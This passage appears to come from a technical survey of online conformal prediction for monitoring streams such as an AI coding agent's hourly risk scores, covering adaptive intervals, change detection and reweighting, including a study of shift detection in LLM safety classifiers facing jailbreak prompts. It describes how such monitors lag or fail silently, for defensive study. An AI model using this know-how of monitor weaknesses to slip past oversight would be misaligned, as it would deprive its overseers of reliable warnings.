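- **Scorecasting** uses a second model to predict the next error's likely size. For the risk monitor, it could learn that errors are larger at noon than at night and widen the interval before noon.

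This combination has long-run coverage for any bounded scorecaster, however poor, because the integrator eventually forces a success or a miss. But the proof still allows coverage to be far from its target for a long time. With C = 1, the excess of misses could reach 17% of the record at hour 10,000 before the correction became infinite.

Coverage is not guaranteed over shorter windows. In a test on Google's share price, local coverage began to swing more widely late in the record. The paper attributes this partly to an integrator that counts every error since the start, and suggests counting only those in a recent window.

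The scorecaster helped most with four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed in eight weeks out of ten, while conformal PID's missed in three. Its scorecaster had been trained on the ensemble's errors in other states. But on some of the Amazon share-price data, a standard scorecaster made coverage and widths more erratic, because there was little pattern left to predict. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) applies the idea behind AgACI to these controllers, combining a library of them instead of relying on a single choice of settings.

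| Method | What sets the speed | Long-run coverage on any data | Guarantee for shorter windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | the operator | yes, gap of order 1/T | loose limit on the share of misses |
| Step of t^(−0.6) | a schedule | yes, gap of order T^(−0.4) | none on arbitrary data |
| AgACI | losses since the start | observed, not proved | none |
| DtACI | mostly recent losses | only if η and σ shrink to zero | pinball loss, one chosen length |
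| SAOCP | losses in each copy's lifetime | randomised version, with conditions | pinball loss, every length |
| Conformal PID | recent errors and excess misses | yes, but slowly | none |

### Good coverage from useless intervals

A monitor that repeatedly issues nine unlimited intervals and then an empty one is worthless, yet it meets the 90% long-run target without using the data. If the target is only an upper limit on misses, always issuing unlimited intervals also meets it. ACI has a milder form of this problem. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that it could achieve 90% coverage by swinging between intervals that are far too wide and ones that are far too narrow, without ever learning the right width.

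One reply is to require low regret as well. Regret is the monitor's total pinball loss minus the loss of the best constant setting, chosen with hindsight. If past errors are perfectly representative of the present, βₜ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the best constant setting then loses 0.045 per hour on average. The useless monitor loses an average of 0.05 in hours when its bounds are unlimited and 0.45 in hours when they are empty, or 0.09 per hour overall. Its regret therefore grows by an average of 0.045 per hour, reaching about 450 after 10,000 hours. ACI with a well-chosen step has regret that grows at most like √T, so requiring low regret excludes the useless monitor.

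On this scale, however, a monitor that always issues unlimited intervals loses 0.05 per hour, barely more than the ideal monitor, because ranks don't measure an interval's width. If the monitor calculates the loss from the errors themselves, each unit of unnecessary width adds α to the loss, so an interval that is far too wide is heavily penalised.

Low regret does not imply good coverage either. Suppose every error is exactly 0.06 and the threshold in hour t is too low by 0.01/t. Every interval misses, but the total loss over 10,000 hours is less than 0.09 because each miss is small. Ramalingam and colleagues point out that this is why Gibbs and Candès needed a separate argument to prove coverage.

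*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows that a stricter version, linearized regret, does imply coverage. Linearized regret replaces each hour's loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the chosen threshold. In the example, the line falls as the threshold rises in every hour, so the regret against a threshold of 1 is more than 8,000. Linearized regret can stay small against every such threshold only if misses and successes balance. The paper uses this link to build a method that needs no step size.

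Liang and colleagues consider regret a poor measure for an operator who wants accurate coverage in each hour. They argue that researchers adopted it largely to avoid assumptions about the data, and that it often has no direct connection to coverage given the history. Gibbs and Candès show that the two are connected under some assumptions. If βₜ has a probability density that stays above a positive level, low regret keeps the working rate close to the ideal one.

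The other reply is to measure the size of the intervals directly. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) makes small average size a second objective alongside the miss rate, because sets that include every possible outcome meet the miss target trivially. Average size is easier for an operator to interpret than regret. It also exposes the nine-and-one monitor immediately, since 90% of that monitor's intervals have unlimited width.

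### What strict long-run coverage costs in calm periods

Low regret and small intervals don't determine how strictly a monitor should control its number of misses. The dividing line in Gui and colleagues' November 2026 theorem is β = 1/2, where β is the exponent that sets how fast the share of misses must approach the target.

The number 1/2 comes from chance variation in the number of misses. Even with perfect intervals, the standard deviation of that number grows like √T and reaches 30 after 10,000 hours. At that point, a guarantee with β = 0.3 and a constant of 0.5 permits a deviation of 315 misses, which perfect intervals will practically never reach. With β = 0.5 the limit is 50, and with β = 0.7 it is 8. To stay within 8, even a monitor given the ideal intervals would have to repeatedly widen or narrow them.

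Below the line, the total number of such replacements stays bounded on average, however long the stream runs. The main source of error is then the need to learn the distribution from data, which no method can avoid. Above the line, the replacements are the main source of error.

Shrinking steps don't reach this optimum. A step of t^(−0.6) gives a guarantee with β = 0.4. That guarantee needn't add error itself, but the threshold keeps moving around its ideal level by an amount proportional to the square root of the step. If the record becomes a hundred times longer, the average hourly error in coverage falls about fourfold with these steps, and tenfold with split conformal prediction that the monitor overrides only when the count reaches its limit.

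For a monitor on a stable stream, this means that the number of misses should be free to vary about as much as it would by chance. An operator who holds the miss rate closer to 10% than that will get less accurate intervals in individual hours. If the stream may change, stricter control can still be worth the loss of accuracy, but the theorem doesn't determine how strict it should be.

### Keeping misses within budget at every moment

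Some operators must cap the number of misses at all times, because each miss uses up a limited resource. For example, an on-call engineer might have time to investigate only one miss every ten hours and be unable to use next week's time early. The total number of misses after every hour t must then be at most t/10. This allows no misses in the first nine hours, and even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will sometimes break the rule by chance.

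Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, calculated the extra width that such a budget requires when the data are stable. The answer depends on when the operator judges the width:

| Total extra width, judged | Grows like | From 100 to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| on average, at one date known in advance | log T | doubles |
| on average, at the worst date up to T | T^(1/3) | 4.6 times as much |
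| in the actual run, at its worst moment in hindsight | √T | 10 times as much |

These are the lowest rates any method can achieve, even one that knows the distribution of errors. They require that narrowing an interval by the same amount adds steadily more misses as the interval shrinks, a condition the paper defines precisely. All three rates grow more slowly than T, so the extra width per interval shrinks towards zero.

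The first row is low because a monitor with a known end date can plan to use its whole budget. Liu's method for this case, Counting, counts the patterns of future misses that would stay within the budget, and sets the chance of a miss in the next hour to the share of those patterns that have one then. With a 10% target and a 20-hour run, it issues nine unlimited intervals and then allows one miss in hours 10 to 19. In hour 20 it brings the total to exactly two misses by issuing an empty interval, which is useless to the engineer on duty.

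A monitor without an end date needs the second method, Barrier. After t steps, Barrier keeps the number of unused misses (t/10 minus the misses so far) between zero and a ceiling of 4 + t^(1/3), rounded up. It favours wide intervals when this number is near zero and narrow ones when it is near the ceiling. In a simulation of 16,380 steps, Barrier's expected total extra width was 18.9 times the width of a full-range interval, or about 0.1% of the full range per step. The best possible policy for that length had an expected total extra width of about 5.7 times the full range.

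In Liu's tests on California house prices, ACI exceeded the budget in every run, by up to 12 misses. A simple guard, which issues a full-range interval whenever another miss would exceed the budget, prevented every violation and made intervals 2.9% wider with one forecaster and 4.1% wider with another. Barrier's intervals were 1.3% and 1.8% narrower than guarded ACI's. On this shuffled, stable data, a strict budget therefore required only slightly wider intervals.

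The budget would also hold on a changing stream if feedback is immediate, but Liu's limits on the extra width would not. After a harmful change, the guard might have to issue full-range intervals much of the time. A budget also does little to guarantee local coverage. After 1,000 hours without a miss, a monitor could miss 111 times in a row and still be within budget. Barrier caps unused misses at 14 at that point, which limits such a run to about 15.

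## Responding to a lasting change in behaviour

Suppose an update to the coding agent makes its hourly risk score permanently harder to forecast. Every method in the previous two sections will eventually return the share of misses to its target, but the operator also needs to know how many hours coverage will be poor before then. That depends mainly on how far the interval has to widen and on how long errors from before the update stay in the calibration set.

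### How long ACI takes to catch up

Suppose that after the update, the working rate αₜ must fall from 0.10 to 0.02 for the intervals to miss 10% of the time. If every interval misses, αₜ falls by 0.0045 per hour, so ACI with γ = 0.005 needs about 18 hours to make this adjustment. If the miss rate rises only to 30%, αₜ falls by an average of 0.005 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.001, per hour, and the same adjustment takes at least 80 hours. ACI therefore takes longer to adjust to a moderate change than to a drastic one, although both produce about 16 more misses than expected.

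The 80 hours are a minimum because the miss rate falls as the interval widens, which slows the adjustment. If the miss rate falls linearly from 30% to 10% as αₜ moves from 0.10 to 0.02, it is still about 17% after 80 hours and reaches 12% only after about 184 hours, or nearly eight days.

| Step size γ | Every interval misses | Miss rate rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18 hours | at least 80 hours |
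| 0.02 | 5 hours | at least 20 hours |
| 0.05 | 2 hours | at least 8 hours |

Larger steps shorten the delay but make the intervals more erratic in calm periods. The intervals also narrow much more slowly than they widen. If a later fix makes the agent predictable again, each success raises αₜ by only 0.0005, so αₜ takes at least 160 hours to return from 0.02 to 0.10.

### Old errors in the calibration set

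These figures assume that the calibration set already contains errors large enough for the intervals to cover the new behaviour. Suppose instead that every error after the update is larger than every error before it, and that the monitor uses the errors from the last 1,000 hours. With a constant working rate of 0.1, the interval extends to the 900th smallest of these errors. For the first 100 hours, the 900th smallest error still comes from before the update, so every interval misses. After 200 hours, 100 of the 200 new errors are above the threshold, and about half of the intervals miss.

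| Hours since the update | Miss rate at a constant working rate of 0.1 | Working rate that would give 10% misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.010 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.020 |
| 500 | 20% | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.100 |

ACI does much better here, but the old errors also hurt its performance. Its first 19 intervals all miss. For the first 45 hours the right working rate is below 0.0045, and at that level a single miss makes the next interval unlimited. The right rate then keeps rising for six weeks as old errors leave the window, so ACI has to keep adjusting long after the agent's behaviour has settled.

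A shorter window discards old errors sooner. With a window of 100 hours instead of 1,000, even a constant working rate would begin to cover some scores after about 10 hours. However, coverage would be less reliable when nothing changes, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points instead of 1. A monitor that never discards errors is the slowest to adapt. With 10,000 old errors and a constant working rate, it would have no coverage for about 1,100 hours.

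### Detecting the change and starting again

The alternative is to keep a long window in calm periods and empty it when the regime changes. For the hourly risk monitor, the procedure could look like this:

1. Keep one interval rule fixed, and test whether its misses are still consistent with 10%.
2. When the test raises an alarm, widen the interval at once, if necessary to the full range from 0 to 1.
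3. Discard the errors from before the change.
4. When nine new errors are available, use the largest of them as the distance from the forecast to either end of the interval. After that, use the ordinary split conformal rule.

Step 1 needs a fixed rule because ACI widens its intervals until the share of misses looks normal again, which hides the evidence of a change. Step 4 narrows the interval only as fast as the new data allow. If the new errors are independent, the standard deviation of the interval's actual coverage is about 9 percentage points with nine errors and 3 points with 99.

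If the operator knows when the behaviour changed, as with a new release of the agent, the monitor can start a new calibration set at that moment without a test. For unannounced changes, the operator has to balance false alarms against late ones. A false alarm discards up to 1,000 errors that were still valid for calibration, which the operator will want back if the disturbance was only a burst. The interval is then useless for nine hours and imprecise for weeks. When an alarm is late, each hour of delay causes 0.9 extra misses if every interval misses, and 0.2 if the miss rate is 30%.

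The betting games used for incident rates show how steep this trade-off is. Every hour, a new bettor starts with one dollar. Each bettor's money is multiplied by 3 after a miss and by 0.78 after a success. These odds are fair at a miss rate of 10%, but the bettors tend to make money if the rate has risen to 30%. The monitor raises an alarm when the bettors' combined money reaches c dollars. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a standard method for detecting changes, and its average time to a false alarm is at least c hours. The delays in the table assume that the change comes just as the betting starts. The monitor usually detects later changes with slightly less delay, because earlier bettors still have some money.

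| Average time to a false alarm, at least | Delay if every interval misses | Delay if 30% miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours (6 weeks) | 6 hours | about 30 hours |
| 10,000 hours (14 months) | 9 hours | about 45 hours |
| 100,000 hours (11 years) | 11 hours | about 60 hours |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 15 hours to the delay for the moderate change, so most operators lose little by setting a strict threshold. The calculation assumes that the fixed interval missed 10% of the time before the change. If its true miss rate was 12%, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

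### The block-coverage test

Liang and colleagues built a complete detect-and-reset method, DriftOCP, around a similar test. It looks at every block of consecutive hours that ends now and began in the current round of monitoring. For a block of L hours with M misses and a 10% target, it calculates

|M − 0.1L|/√L

and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold σ (sigma) for any block. Dividing by √L puts blocks of different lengths on the same scale, since the number of misses varies by chance in proportion to √L.

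The test has to check many starting points because deviations can cancel out. Suppose a round has no misses in its first 100 hours and 10 misses in the next 20. The miss rate is 8% over the whole 120 hours, which looks harmless, but 50% over the last 20.

Between alarms, DriftOCP works in rounds that triple in length, lasting 3, 9, 27, 81 hours and so on. It keeps the interval's threshold fixed during each round and sets it from the errors of the previous round. After an alarm, it returns to a three-hour round. It keeps the old threshold for those three hours, because it has no other, and then recalibrates on the three new errors.

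The method is weakest just after a reset because it does not correct for small samples. It sets the threshold so that the share of available errors above it is as close as possible to 10%. With three errors, the threshold is the largest one, which covers the next observation only 75% of the time on average. With nine errors it can be the second largest (80%), and with 27 the fourth largest (86%). The split conformal rule is a better choice at this stage for an operator who worries more about misses than about width, even though its intervals are unlimited for nine hours.

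Liang and colleagues measure error as the gap between the chance of a miss and 10% in each hour, summed over the record. If the data change abruptly N times in T hours, DriftOCP's total error is at most of order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on this rate. Three changes roughly double the bound on average hourly error compared with none. The proof requires a forecaster trained on separate data and independent observations, and hourly risk scores may well not be independent.

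The threshold in the theorem is far too high for practical use. For the round that starts at hour 1,093 it is about 70. Exceeding that would take about 6,000 consecutive misses, but the round lasts only 2,187 hours. In their experiments, Liang and colleagues set the threshold, σ, to 4 and ignored blocks shorter than ten observations. At that setting, 20 consecutive misses raise the alarm, but a 30% miss rate takes roughly 400 hours to do so, and intervals too wide to ever miss take 1,600. When nothing has changed, the standard deviation of the statistic is only 0.3, so a threshold of 4 prevents nearly all false alarms but makes real ones very late. With σ = 1.5, six misses in ten hours would raise the alarm, and a 30% miss rate would take about 56 hours. At the target miss rate, the probability of six misses in any given ten hours is 0.015%.

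The DriftOCP simulations ran for 10,000 steps. In one, the noise quadrupled at step 4,000 and increased again at step 7,000. In the others, the forecasts became steadily more biased, the noise grew gradually, or nothing changed. The best step size for quantile tracking was different in each case, since large steps did badly on stable data and small ones lagged behind the changes. In every case, DriftOCP did about as well as quantile tracking with the best step size chosen in hindsight. These changes were large, so the simulations provide little evidence about the moderate ones that the test is slow to detect.

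A second version of the method also retrains the forecaster. It calibrates only on the latest round but trains on all data since monitoring began, including data from before the change. The operator can therefore discard old errors without discarding old training data.

### Conformal test martingales

A test based on misses uses only whether each hour was a miss. A conformal test martingale also uses the rank of each new error. For each new error, it first computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of all errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as it, with ties broken at random. If the new error is the fifth largest of 1,000, p is about 0.005. As long as the errors are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

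A bettor can therefore bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses three bets. The first multiplies the bettor's money by 1.5 − p and pays off when errors are unusually large. The second multiplies it by 0.5 + p and pays off when errors are unusually small. The third leaves it unchanged. Each bet is fair if p is uniform, so by Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

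If every error after the update is larger than nearly all the earlier ones, the first bet multiplies the money by almost 1.5 every hour, and the money passes 100 after about 12 hours. If the change is more moderate, with 30% of the new errors falling among what used to be the largest 10% and the rest spread evenly, the same bet takes about 97 hours to reach 100. The bettor who wagers specifically on a 30% miss rate takes about 30 hours.

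The timing of a bet also matters, because someone who had bet on large errors throughout 1,000 calm hours would have about 10⁻²⁰ dollars left when the update arrived. Prinster and colleagues deal with this by constantly moving money between the three bets. They also offer a Shiryaev–Roberts version in which new bettors keep joining.

### Absorbing harmless changes in the inputs

Martingales of this kind detect changes in the data whether or not the changes reduce coverage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points and had almost no correlation with the size of the detected shift.

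A model's reliance on a single input feature was a better predictor of coverage loss, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. However, one model drew 43% of its total feature importance from one feature and lost almost no coverage. The relationship was also much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted trees in the main experiment.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When the researchers changed the pole's mass, the controller received inputs unlike those in its training but usually kept the pole upright.

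WATCH is designed to ignore such changes. It uses weighted conformal prediction, which gives past cases more weight if they resemble current ones. Suppose database tasks used to make up 10% of the coding agent's work and now make up 40%. Errors from past database tasks then get a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and all others get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The reweighted errors show what errors to expect under the new mix of tasks. If database tasks are harder to forecast, the interval widens by the right amount, and the larger errors no longer count as evidence of a change in behaviour.

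These weights are ratios of probability densities, and the monitor has to estimate them. WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converts its predicted probabilities into weights. A separate martingale computed only from the inputs determines when this reweighting should begin.

Comparing the two martingales also suggests a cause. If only the input martingale raises an alarm, the task mix has changed and the weights have corrected for it. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work, for example because the agent has begun a new type of task. If only the weighted martingale does, this suggests that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. However, an alarm from the weighted martingale could also mean that the classifier estimated the weights badly.

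Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets, each with 3,000 test observations and a change after the 500th. When the change was harmless, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three. The weighted martingale avoided them, kept coverage at its 90% target and narrowed its intervals.

The weighted martingale took 121 to 183 observations on average to raise an alarm after a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the misses directly, took 514 to 985 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The gap was much smaller between the versions that control only the average time to a false alarm, with the martingale taking 104 to 150 observations and the betting test 107 to 224. Ordinary martingales were as fast as weighted ones, so the weights helped only by preventing unnecessary alarms.

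In tests on distorted images, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one. For the most severe distortions, its average delay was also shorter, at 130 observations instead of 170. The paper also reports fewer missed alarms, but its table shows slightly more of them for handwritten digits and for the mildest distortion of photographs.

### Detection and reweighting for safety classifiers

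*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested both ideas on models that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. The detection experiment had 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shifted prompts, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. In each run the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompts that mixed languages.

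The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 of the stream using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a change, recorded the statistic's highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the change and the paired stream without a change triggered none. The average delay in these runs was 39.7 scores with the window of 100. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because the alarm came too early or the paired stream also triggered one.

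The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrased prompts took 28 scores to detect with DeBERTa, a small classifier, but 86 with the much larger ShieldGemma. Prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to fool a classifier, took 37 scores with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard. A threshold or window that suits one classifier may therefore work poorly for another.

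These results are easy to overrate because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were not. The monitor may only have detected that harmful prompts had become more common. As Leong points out, the benchmark doesn't measure whether the classifiers became less accurate. In one of the five conditions, the software cut off long prompts so early that only harmless text remained in two thirds of them.

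False alarms are a bigger obstacle in practice. Between 2% and 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a change triggered a false alarm, depending on the classifier. A service that handles 10,000 prompts a day processes the equivalent of 20 such streams. If the streams were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per day would be between 33% and 86%.

Real traffic also varies more than a test set. When Leong mixed ordinary requests with code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong tested only one classifier, but setting the threshold this way is simple enough to do for any classifier.

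The other experiment tested the step after the alarm, in which the system reweights its calibration examples to restore 90% coverage. To estimate the weights, the system used a logistic classifier that distinguished old prompts from new ones based on the safety classifier's internal representation of each prompt. It limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four safety classifiers, reweighting failed without a visible error. The representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so with only a few hundred examples the logistic classifier could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every old prompt as unlike the new ones, so every calibration example got the minimum weight of 0.1, which has the same effect as no reweighting. Llama Guard's coverage on jailbreak prompts fell by 35 percentage points after the shift, and reweighting recovered only 2 of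 those points.

The effective sample size, which practitioners often check, didn't reveal the problem either. It drops when a few examples carry most of the weight, but here it was about 300 out of 300 because the weights were all the same. Since that value looks ideal, an operator should also check how many weights are at their lower or upper limit.

When reweighting works, it can restore much of a classifier's lost coverage. The fourth classifier, DeBERTa, fell from 91% to 39.5% coverage on paraphrased prompts, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%.

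Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights fixed most of the problem for the two largest classifiers. On jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. With 128 dimensions, both failed again. Leong didn't repeat this on the other kinds of shift. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so the labels changed too, which weights based on inputs are not designed to handle. The collapse is a more dependable finding than the fix, and it is relevant to WATCH because WATCH also estimates its weights by separating old inputs from new ones.

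### A wrong centre or a wrong width

A change can also make the forecasts consistently too high or too low. Suppose that after the update, actual risk scores exceed the forecasts by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval centred on the forecast has to extend 0.076 on either side to cover 90% of the scores. An interval centred 0.05 higher would have to extend only 0.033 on either side. ACI in its usual form adjusts the width but not the centre, so it settles on an interval more than twice as wide as necessary.

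The direction of the misses distinguishes a wrong centre from errors that have only become more variable. A wrong centre puts nearly all the misses on one side of the interval, while more variable errors put them on both sides.

*Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, Sai Krishna J. and Kumar, 2026) adds a correction for the interval's centre. The monitor estimates the bias with a running average of the signed errors, in which the newest error has a weight of 5%. It moves the interval by this average and recalculates the past errors around the new centre. After a sudden change, the average reflects half of the bias within 14 steps and 90% of it within 45. The monitor applies the correction only if the estimated bias exceeds half the median distance of recent errors from their median, to avoid reacting to noise. ACI's long-run guarantee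 still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the intervals are centred.

The table shows the average results for target coverage of 90%, γ = 0.005 and four forecasting horizons. Half of the runs used a regression model that was never retrained, and the other half used a model that predicts no change from the latest value.

| Data | Coverage, ACI / corrected | Width, ACI / corrected |
|---|---|---|
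| Simulated shift in the mean | 89.9% / 89.9% | 5.68 / 4.71 |
| Simulated shift in mean and variance | 89.8% / 89.8% | 8.07 / 6.49 |
| Simulated shift in variance only | 89.9% / 89.9% | 5.42 / 5.43 |
| Simulated, no shift | 90.0% / 90.0% | 4.07 / 4.08 |
| Household electricity use | 91.7% / 91.7% | 3.24 / 3.45 |
| Transformer temperature | 89.6% / 89.3% | 8.96 / 9.43 |
| Weather | 87.5% / 87.5% | 6.66 / 7.69 |

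Only the regression model benefited. The other model corrects itself as soon as it receives a value from the new regime, so it has no lasting bias to remove.

The correction widened the intervals by 5% to 15% on all three real datasets. Lade and colleagues explain that these records contained no clear shift, so the running average mostly followed noise. They describe the loss as statistically insignificant, but they used a one-sided test for improvement, which was not suited to detecting harm. An operator should therefore use the correction for a forecaster that is rarely retrained, and only after its errors have clearly moved to one side.

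### Recomputing old errors after retraining

Most operators will eventually retrain a forecaster that has become inaccurate. The old forecaster's errors then keep the interval too wide until they leave the calibration window, even though the forecasts are good again. For example, if the old forecaster was wrong by 0.20 in the first hour after the update and the retrained one would have been wrong by only 0.05, the calibration set still contains the error of 0.20.

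The monitor can't simply run the new forecaster on past hours, because its errors on hours it was trained on are too small. It would have to retrain the forecaster once for each past hour, leaving that hour out. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, avoid this with a known shortcut for kernel ridge regression and similar methods, whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes. If S is the weight that an hour's own outcome has in the fitted value for that hour, the error without that hour is

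(actual value − fitted value)/(1 − S)

For example, if the fitted error is 0.04 and S = 0.2, the corrected error is 0.05. Each time an observation arrives, the monitor recalculates every error in its window this way, and ACI or one of its variants then sets the working rate as usual. Computing time per step grows with the square of the window length, whereas with full retraining it grows with the fourth power.

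Jun and Ohn tested this on two simulated streams of 1,000 observations in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after the 250th. Both versions used the same type of forecaster, ordinary ACI and a 90% target. On the first stream, fixed past errors gave 95.5% coverage and an average width of 4.13, while recomputed errors gave 90.5% coverage and a width of 2.89, which is 30% narrower. On the second stream, recomputing the errors reduced coverage from 93.7% to 90.3% and the width from 2.63 to 2.13. The improvement was similar for four other ways of setting the working rate, including AgACI and DtACI.

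Jun and Ohn also tested the methods on the share price of the insurer AIG before and after September 2008. Coverage with recomputed errors stayed nearly constant, while the methods with fixed errors lost coverage sharply and recovered only gradually. The window stayed at 250 observations throughout, and Jun and Ohn acknowledge that its length strongly affects the results. The shortcut also doesn't apply to most neural networks. An operator who forecasts with one would have to either start a new calibration set after each retraining or hold back some recent hours of data from training and calibrate on them.

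Even without recomputed errors, retraining can limit how much ACI widens the bounds after a change. Lin and colleagues combined retraining with ACI in a monitor that predicts collisions of autonomous cars. ACI alone kept its coverage guarantee on unfamiliar data, but its wider bounds led to more unnecessary warnings. Updating the predictor reduced these warnings, and the monitor still caught most of the dangerous situations in time. The monitor keeps predictors for different conditions and chooses among them while the car is driving, so it doesn't have to relearn earlier conditions when they return.

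## Responding to bursts of anomalies

A lasting change gives a monitor time to adjust, but a burst may end before the bounds have widened enough. Suppose a faulty tool makes the coding agent retry failed commands for 20 hours, and every hourly risk score falls outside its interval. With a target miss rate of α = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.005, these misses lower ACI's working rate αₜ from 0.10 to 0.01. If the next 180 scores all fall inside their intervals, αₜ returns to 0.10. The 200-hour record then has exactly 10% misses, even though the bound failed throughout the 20 hours when the operator needed it.

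Recovery usually takes longer than 180 hours, because some of the widened intervals will miss too. Gibbs and Candès describe the average movement of αₜ with a "noiseless" update, which replaces each miss with its probability. If past errors represent ordinary hours well, this update halves the gap between αₜ and 0.10 about every 139 hours. After 180 hours, αₜ would be only about 0.063.

If the burst continues, the 23rd consecutive miss takes αₜ below zero and makes the next interval unlimited. From then on, as long as the calibration set contains no errors as large as the new ones, ACI produces about nine unlimited intervals for every miss.

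Quiet periods instead make the bounds too narrow. When αₜ rises from 0.10 to 0.20 over 200 hours without a miss, the interval becomes 22% narrower if the errors are normally distributed. The bounds are therefore narrowest just before the next burst.

### Counting misses in a row

Average coverage does not depend on the order of the misses, so an operator also needs a measure of how they cluster. In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) propose the miss-streak length, which is the average length of an unbroken run of misses. They compare two records of 15 observations, each with three misses and 80% coverage. The miss-streak length is 1.5 for the record with two consecutive misses and a separate third, and 3 for the record with all three in a row.

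If every interval misses with probability α regardless of earlier results, the expected length of a run of consecutive misses is 1/(1 − α), or 1.11 for a 10% target miss rate. An average length of exactly 1 suggests that the monitor overreacts, because it means that a success follows every miss.

This average can hide one long run. If 1,000 hours contain the 20-hour burst and 80 isolated misses, the average miss streak is 100/81, or 1.23 hours. The longest run is more revealing here, since chance alone would typically produce a longest run of about three hours.

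Feldman and colleagues also define a miss counter, which rises by one with each consecutive miss and returns to zero after a success. Its ideal average is α/(1 − α), or 0.11. In the same 1,000 hours it averages 0.29, because the burst adds 1 + 2 + … + 20, or 210, to the total.

Rolling RC extends ACI's update to other losses, so it can control this counter directly. On five datasets of energy use, traffic, wind power and electricity prices, controlling only coverage left the counter's average above 0.11. Controlling the counter brought that average down to the target and kept coverage valid. The proof requires a bounded loss, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to cap the counter.

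The drawback is a much stronger reaction to short runs of misses. If the hourly monitor used the counter to adjust αₜ, six consecutive misses would make the next interval unlimited, instead of 23. αₜ would then need at least 183 successes to return to 0.10.

### Why clustered incidents carry less information

Bursts also make the auditors' bound on the incident rate too narrow. The textbook interval assumes that each session provides independent evidence, but ten sessions that hit the same faulty tool provide little more than one. If sessions come in clusters of m, and outcomes within a cluster have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the estimated rate grows by the design effect:

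1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is a session's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 sessions in the cluster. With ten sessions per cluster and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 10,000 audited sessions then count as about 3,600 independent ones, and the bounds should be about 1.7 (√2.8) times as wide. After 100 incidents, the textbook 95% interval of 0.80% to 1.20% becomes 0.67% to 1.33%. Weak correlation matters as much if the clusters are large. A correlation of only 0.02 among all 100 sessions audited on the same day gives a design effect of 3.0.

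Auditing more sessions from the same clusters soon stops helping. With ρ = 0.2, sessions from 1,000 clusters can never provide more information than 5,000 independent sessions (1,000/0.2). In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agent benchmarks, where more runs of the same tasks don't replace new tasks. They treat all runs of a task as one cluster. In a simulation with 40 clusters, their joint 95% bounds based on the normal distribution had only 90.6% to 93.5% coverage, while more cautious bounds based on the t distribution had 96.4% to 97.6%. A monitor that has recorded three bursts has similarly weak evidence about bursts, however many incidents each one contained.

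Auditors who don't know ρ can estimate the design effect from the daily counts. If the counts average one incident but have a variance of 3, about three times what independent sessions would produce, the design effect is about 3. An overdispersed count model builds this extra variation into the forecast. The beta-binomial model, for example, assumes that each day has its own incident rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. With an average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.02, it gives these probabilities for a day's audit:

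| Incidents in 100 sessions | Independent sessions | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 58% |
| Two or fewer | 92% | 87% |
| Four or more | 2% | 8% |

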